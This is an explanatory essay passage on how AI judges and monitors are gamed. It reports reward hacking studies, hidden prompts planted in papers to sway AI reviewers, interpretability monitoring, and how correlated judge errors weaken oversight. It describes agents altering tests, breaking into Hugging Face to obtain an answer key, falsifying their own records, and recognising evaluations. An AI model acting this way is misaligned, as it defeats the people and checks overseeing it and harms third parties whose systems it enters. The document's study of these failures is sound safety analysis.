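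LLM judges look much better when nobody has trained a model against them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave AI agents 154 hard programming problems and test files they could read or alter. On clearly stated problems, OpenAI's Codex hacked in 0.7% of attempts and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1%. On nine problems where the tests rejected some valid answers, the rates were 44% and 33%.

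As a judge, GPT-5 caught every clear hack and wrongly flagged one honest solution, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four hacks. This suggests that greater capability helped, but the sample of 308 solutions contained only 12 hacks. By the reported rates, about four of those were on clearly stated problems.

Gabor and colleagues compare their results with reports from developers and evaluators. In 2025, the evaluator METR found hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%). METR's figures imply a catch rate of 83% and a false-positive rate of 4.6%, so with hacking that rare, only about 30% of flags would be correct. Anthropic reported that its classifier flagged 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts at a set of coding tasks prone to hacking, but only 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

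Some newer tests give far higher rates. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven agents to build models that predict values in a dataset. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but not the score on hidden data. The agents cheated in 57.1% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 76.1%, GPT-5.4 in 50.0% and Kimi K2.5 in 20.8%, although more than half of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments. Explicit warnings against such shortcuts reduced the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

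These tasks were designed to tempt agents to hack, so the rates on them can't be compared directly with METR's 2.3% or taken as a sign that hacking is rising. The study's LLM judges also saw scores on data the agents couldn't access, which gave them independent information, as an employer's report does for a tax office.

Some agents have gone further than altering a test file. Wong and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that agents running on an internal model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answer key for a cybersecurity benchmark. Reward hacking is one suggested explanation.

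### Hidden instructions in research papers

People game AI judges too, including those that help review scientific papers. In mid-2025, several preprints turned out to contain instructions to AI reviewers, in white or tiny text that human readers would miss. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an audit that July found 18 such preprints. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists ten that demanded a positive review, and others that told the reviewer to recommend acceptance or praise particular strengths.

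The early hidden instructions to AI reviewers were crude. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one and found no clear effect, because the AI reviewer rated the paper highly even without the instruction and still listed weaknesses with it. In later experiments, hidden instructions did raise scores. Wang and colleagues report that some models were highly vulnerable while others were much more resistant.

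Authors can also influence AI reviewers without hiding anything. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, researchers repeatedly rewrote papers in response to an AI reviewer's feedback, without changing the methods, data or results. This succeeded 75.1% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. Clearer writing can be a real improvement, so not all of that gain is manipulation. But a reviewer that responds to presentation is easy to game if it misses broken reasoning, as AI reviewers did in another study. Their scores changed no more after 391 edits that broke the link between a paper's evidence and its claims than after harmless edits.

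Conferences have mostly responded with rules instead of better AI reviewers. AISTATS 2026, a machine-learning conference, banned reviewers from using language models and treated hidden instructions that favour a paper as misconduct. ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, hid randomised markers in papers to catch reviewers who used a language model after agreeing not to. It checked suspicious cases by hand and penalised the reviewers responsible. In tests of a similar method, a planted citation appeared in 98.6% of AI-written reviews. Reviewers can adapt too, because rephrasing can weaken such markers.

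## How far does the record carry over from these fields to AI?

A spammer is an outsider to the mail provider, and so is an author who hides instructions in a paper to the conference. An AI model in training is different because the company that judges it also builds it. The histories of spam and fraud may therefore make the developer's position look worse than it is. They may also make it look better than it is, because no spammer has ever improved as fast as AI models do.

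### What a developer can do and a mail provider can't

A mail provider can't change what a spammer earns from a sale, but an AI developer sets the rewards its model is trained on. It decides how to score each answer and which tasks the model practises, so it can choose tasks on which honest work usually succeeds. It can also leave out tasks it can't check, but then the model gets no practice on them, and they may be the tasks people most want help with.

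A blocked spammer can register a new domain and carry on, whereas a developer can retrain or withdraw a model that cheats. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic wasn't responding to a model caught gaming a judge, but the pause shows that a developer can hold a system back. Withdrawal works only if somebody notices the problem, and the developer may lose sales while competitors carry on.

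Developers can also *keep some judges out of training*. Spammers can test messages on a public filter until one passes, but a model can't practise against a judge that never scores it. This protection is incomplete, because tricks learned against one judge often work on others, as Wong and colleagues found. It also weakens with repeated use, because a developer who releases whichever version passes may be selecting one whose cheating the judge misses. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model that all cheat, and a held-back judge has an independent 10% chance of missing the cheating in each, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

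### Looking inside the model

A developer can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a question and answering it, whereas a tax office has no comparable record of a taxpayer's thoughts. If researchers could interpret activations reliably, the activations would give the judge a second source of evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, has argued for this research in an essay. He wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him that researchers were on the right track, but that their work lagged behind AI as a whole.

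Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model turns an activation into a written explanation and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction, because nobody can directly check whether an explanation is true. Reconstruction accuracy is an imperfect measure of truth, and the explanations sometimes mention details that never appeared in the conversation. Researchers can spot those by checking the conversation, but false statements about a model's reasoning are harder to catch.

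To test the tool, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, an auditor with the tool identified the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for an auditor with other tools. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The tool also helped in a real case, when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task and the tool's explanations indicated that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection.

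Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. But Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns more generally, in its *Technical primer* (2026), that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

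Developers could also spoil this evidence by training on it. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises the concern that rewarding models for harmless-looking activations would encourage them to satisfy whoever reads the explanations. Wong and colleagues saw something similar when they penalised a model based on a probe of its internal activity.

### How training helps the manipulator

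A spammer has to think of a trick, but training can find one by trial and error without anyone intending it. Suppose a model finds a trick in one of every 10,000 attempts and makes a million attempts during training. Training will reward the trick about 100 times even if it never becomes more common, and in practice each reward makes it more likely. Unless the developer adds a penalty, a failed trick also gets no less reward than a failed honest attempt, so the effort that deters people in the economic models has little effect here.

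A trick that a model learns in training is also available to every copy from the day of release, whereas a fraudster with a good method has reason to keep it from rivals, and newcomers must learn it for themselves. But once the developer discovers the model's trick, a single successful correction can fix all the copies.

The judged system may also become more capable than the judge. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that LLM judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. This happens because a judge without an answer key accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers that differ. Training a stronger model against such a judge can reward the model for repeating the judge's mistakes.

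In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. If he is right, success in overseeing current models is weak evidence about overseeing future ones. The five older fields don't settle the question, because none of them had manipulators who became much more capable than the people and software judging them.

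### How many failures are tolerable?

If a judge catches a share *c* of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

1 − *cᴺ*

A judge with a 99.99% chance of catching each manipulation attempt would miss about 10 in 100,000. The chance that it stops all 100,000 is about 1 in 22,000. Even with 7,000 attempts, a manipulator has roughly even odds of succeeding at least once.

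A mail provider can tolerate 10 spam messages in 100,000. A developer could accept a similar failure rate for a model that drafts letters, summarises meetings or suggests code that a programmer will review, because each failure does little damage and somebody can usually correct it. An AI agent that makes payments might also be acceptable if the developer limits the possible loss. If each payment were capped at £100, 10 fraudulent payments would cost at most £1,000.

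The same rate would be unacceptable for a system that could shut down a power grid, copy itself out of the company's control or tamper with the training of its successor. The harm from one success might be irreversible, and if the system disabled its monitor, nothing would check its next attempt. To keep the chance of any success in 100,000 attempts below 1%, the judge could miss at most about 1 in 10 million.

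Showing that a judge is this reliable would take about 30 million realistic test attempts without a miss, by the same statistical rule that applied to Pangram's false positives. Butler and Finelli similarly argued, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that statistical testing can't feasibly establish the reliability needed in software on which lives depend. For the most dangerous uses, a developer therefore has more reason to restrict what the system can do than to trust a very high catch rate.

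A judge has a better chance of catching an attack that takes many steps. If a monitor has an independent 30% chance of noticing each of ten steps, the whole attack goes unnoticed less than 3% of the time. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that, in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but that system wasn't running at the time.

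### Judges that fail together

These calculations all assume that the judge's errors are independent, which is their weakest point. Suppose one trick in 10,000 fools the judge every time and the others never do. The catch rate for a randomly chosen trick is still 99.99%. But a manipulator who keeps trying new tricks will find one that works after about 10,000 attempts on average, and can then reuse it. Of 100,000 attempts, about 90,000 will succeed, compared with 10 if errors were independent, unless the developer notices and fixes the error.

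A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes. If each judge misses a share *p* of bad items, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail together. The table shows how a correlation of 0.3 affects pairs of judges.

| Each judge misses | Both miss, independent errors | Both miss, correlation of 0.3 |
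|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 15.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% |

The correlation less than doubles the number of shared misses when each judge misses 30%, but multiplies it by about 300 when each misses 0.1%. Relying on very accurate judges together is therefore much less safe than one would expect from their separate error rates.

A correlation of this size is realistic. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether simple claims were true. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.25 for the models' written verdicts and 0.28 for probes of their internal activity. Using probes reduced the share of false claims that both judges accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate, since the probes' errors were no more independent.

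Choosing models from different families didn't help much either. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the share of jointly accepted false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested larger panels. Nine models from seven families judged how the two sentences in a pair related to each other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. For *n* judges with an average correlation of *ρ*, the number of effective independent votes is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 2.6.

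All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If the judges had been independent, this would be expected to happen less than once. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges. Some items were hard even for people, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

Correlated judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, a panel of 21 combinations of models and instructions was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every individual judge. Errors overlapped less between model families than within them, so mixing families helped more in this study than in the test by Gorbett and colleagues.

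Improving the judges may make the problem worse. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports the same trend and finds that LLM judges favour models similar to themselves. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model. This matters in practice because AI monitors are "often built from the developers' own internal models" (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*).

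Long before LLMs, engineers found that programs written separately can fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students separately write a program for the same missile-defence task. In a million tests, 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, but on some tests as many as eight failed together, because different students had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

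Contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. If two judges both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, they share an error. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, checking for such contradictions accounted for 30–78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written verdicts. It can't detect an error if both judges consistently believe the false version.

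An outside check is more useful, but its effect depends on how much power the developer gives it. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), replacing one of seven judges' votes with a separate verification signal improved accuracy by more than ten percentage points when the vote was 4–3. When at least five judges agreed, it changed nothing, because one vote can't overturn a majority that large. A check meant to catch shared errors therefore needs the power to overrule the panel. It also needs its own evidence, like the readings engineers took in Gujarat.

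### Reward hacking and deliberate deception

The record seems most relevant to ordinary reward hacking. A model that rewrites its tests to earn points resembles a site owner who buys links, since both respond to what the judge rewards. The model can do this without a wider plan or any wish to mislead people. Attempts are frequent, so developers can count them, study the failures and measure whether a change helps.

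Spammers and fraudsters have to deceive people repeatedly to make money, and evaluators can learn from each attempt. An AI system that deliberately deceives its developers could instead behave well for as long as it expected someone to check, then act once when the stakes were high. Until then, evaluators would see almost no attempts, just as they would with an honest system.

A catch rate measured in tests may also reveal little if the system can recognise a test. Anthropic's tool found signs that Claude suspected an evaluation on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations sampled from users who had agreed to share their data. The tool can be wrong, and suspecting a test isn't deception, but a system would have to recognise tests in order to behave well only during them.

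Some cases fall between the two. According to Henry, METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched ways to alter or delete their own records because they mistakenly believed a scorer would read them. The agents apparently wanted a better score, as in ordinary reward hacking, but they tried to get it by falsifying evidence that investigators later needed. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the records it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.
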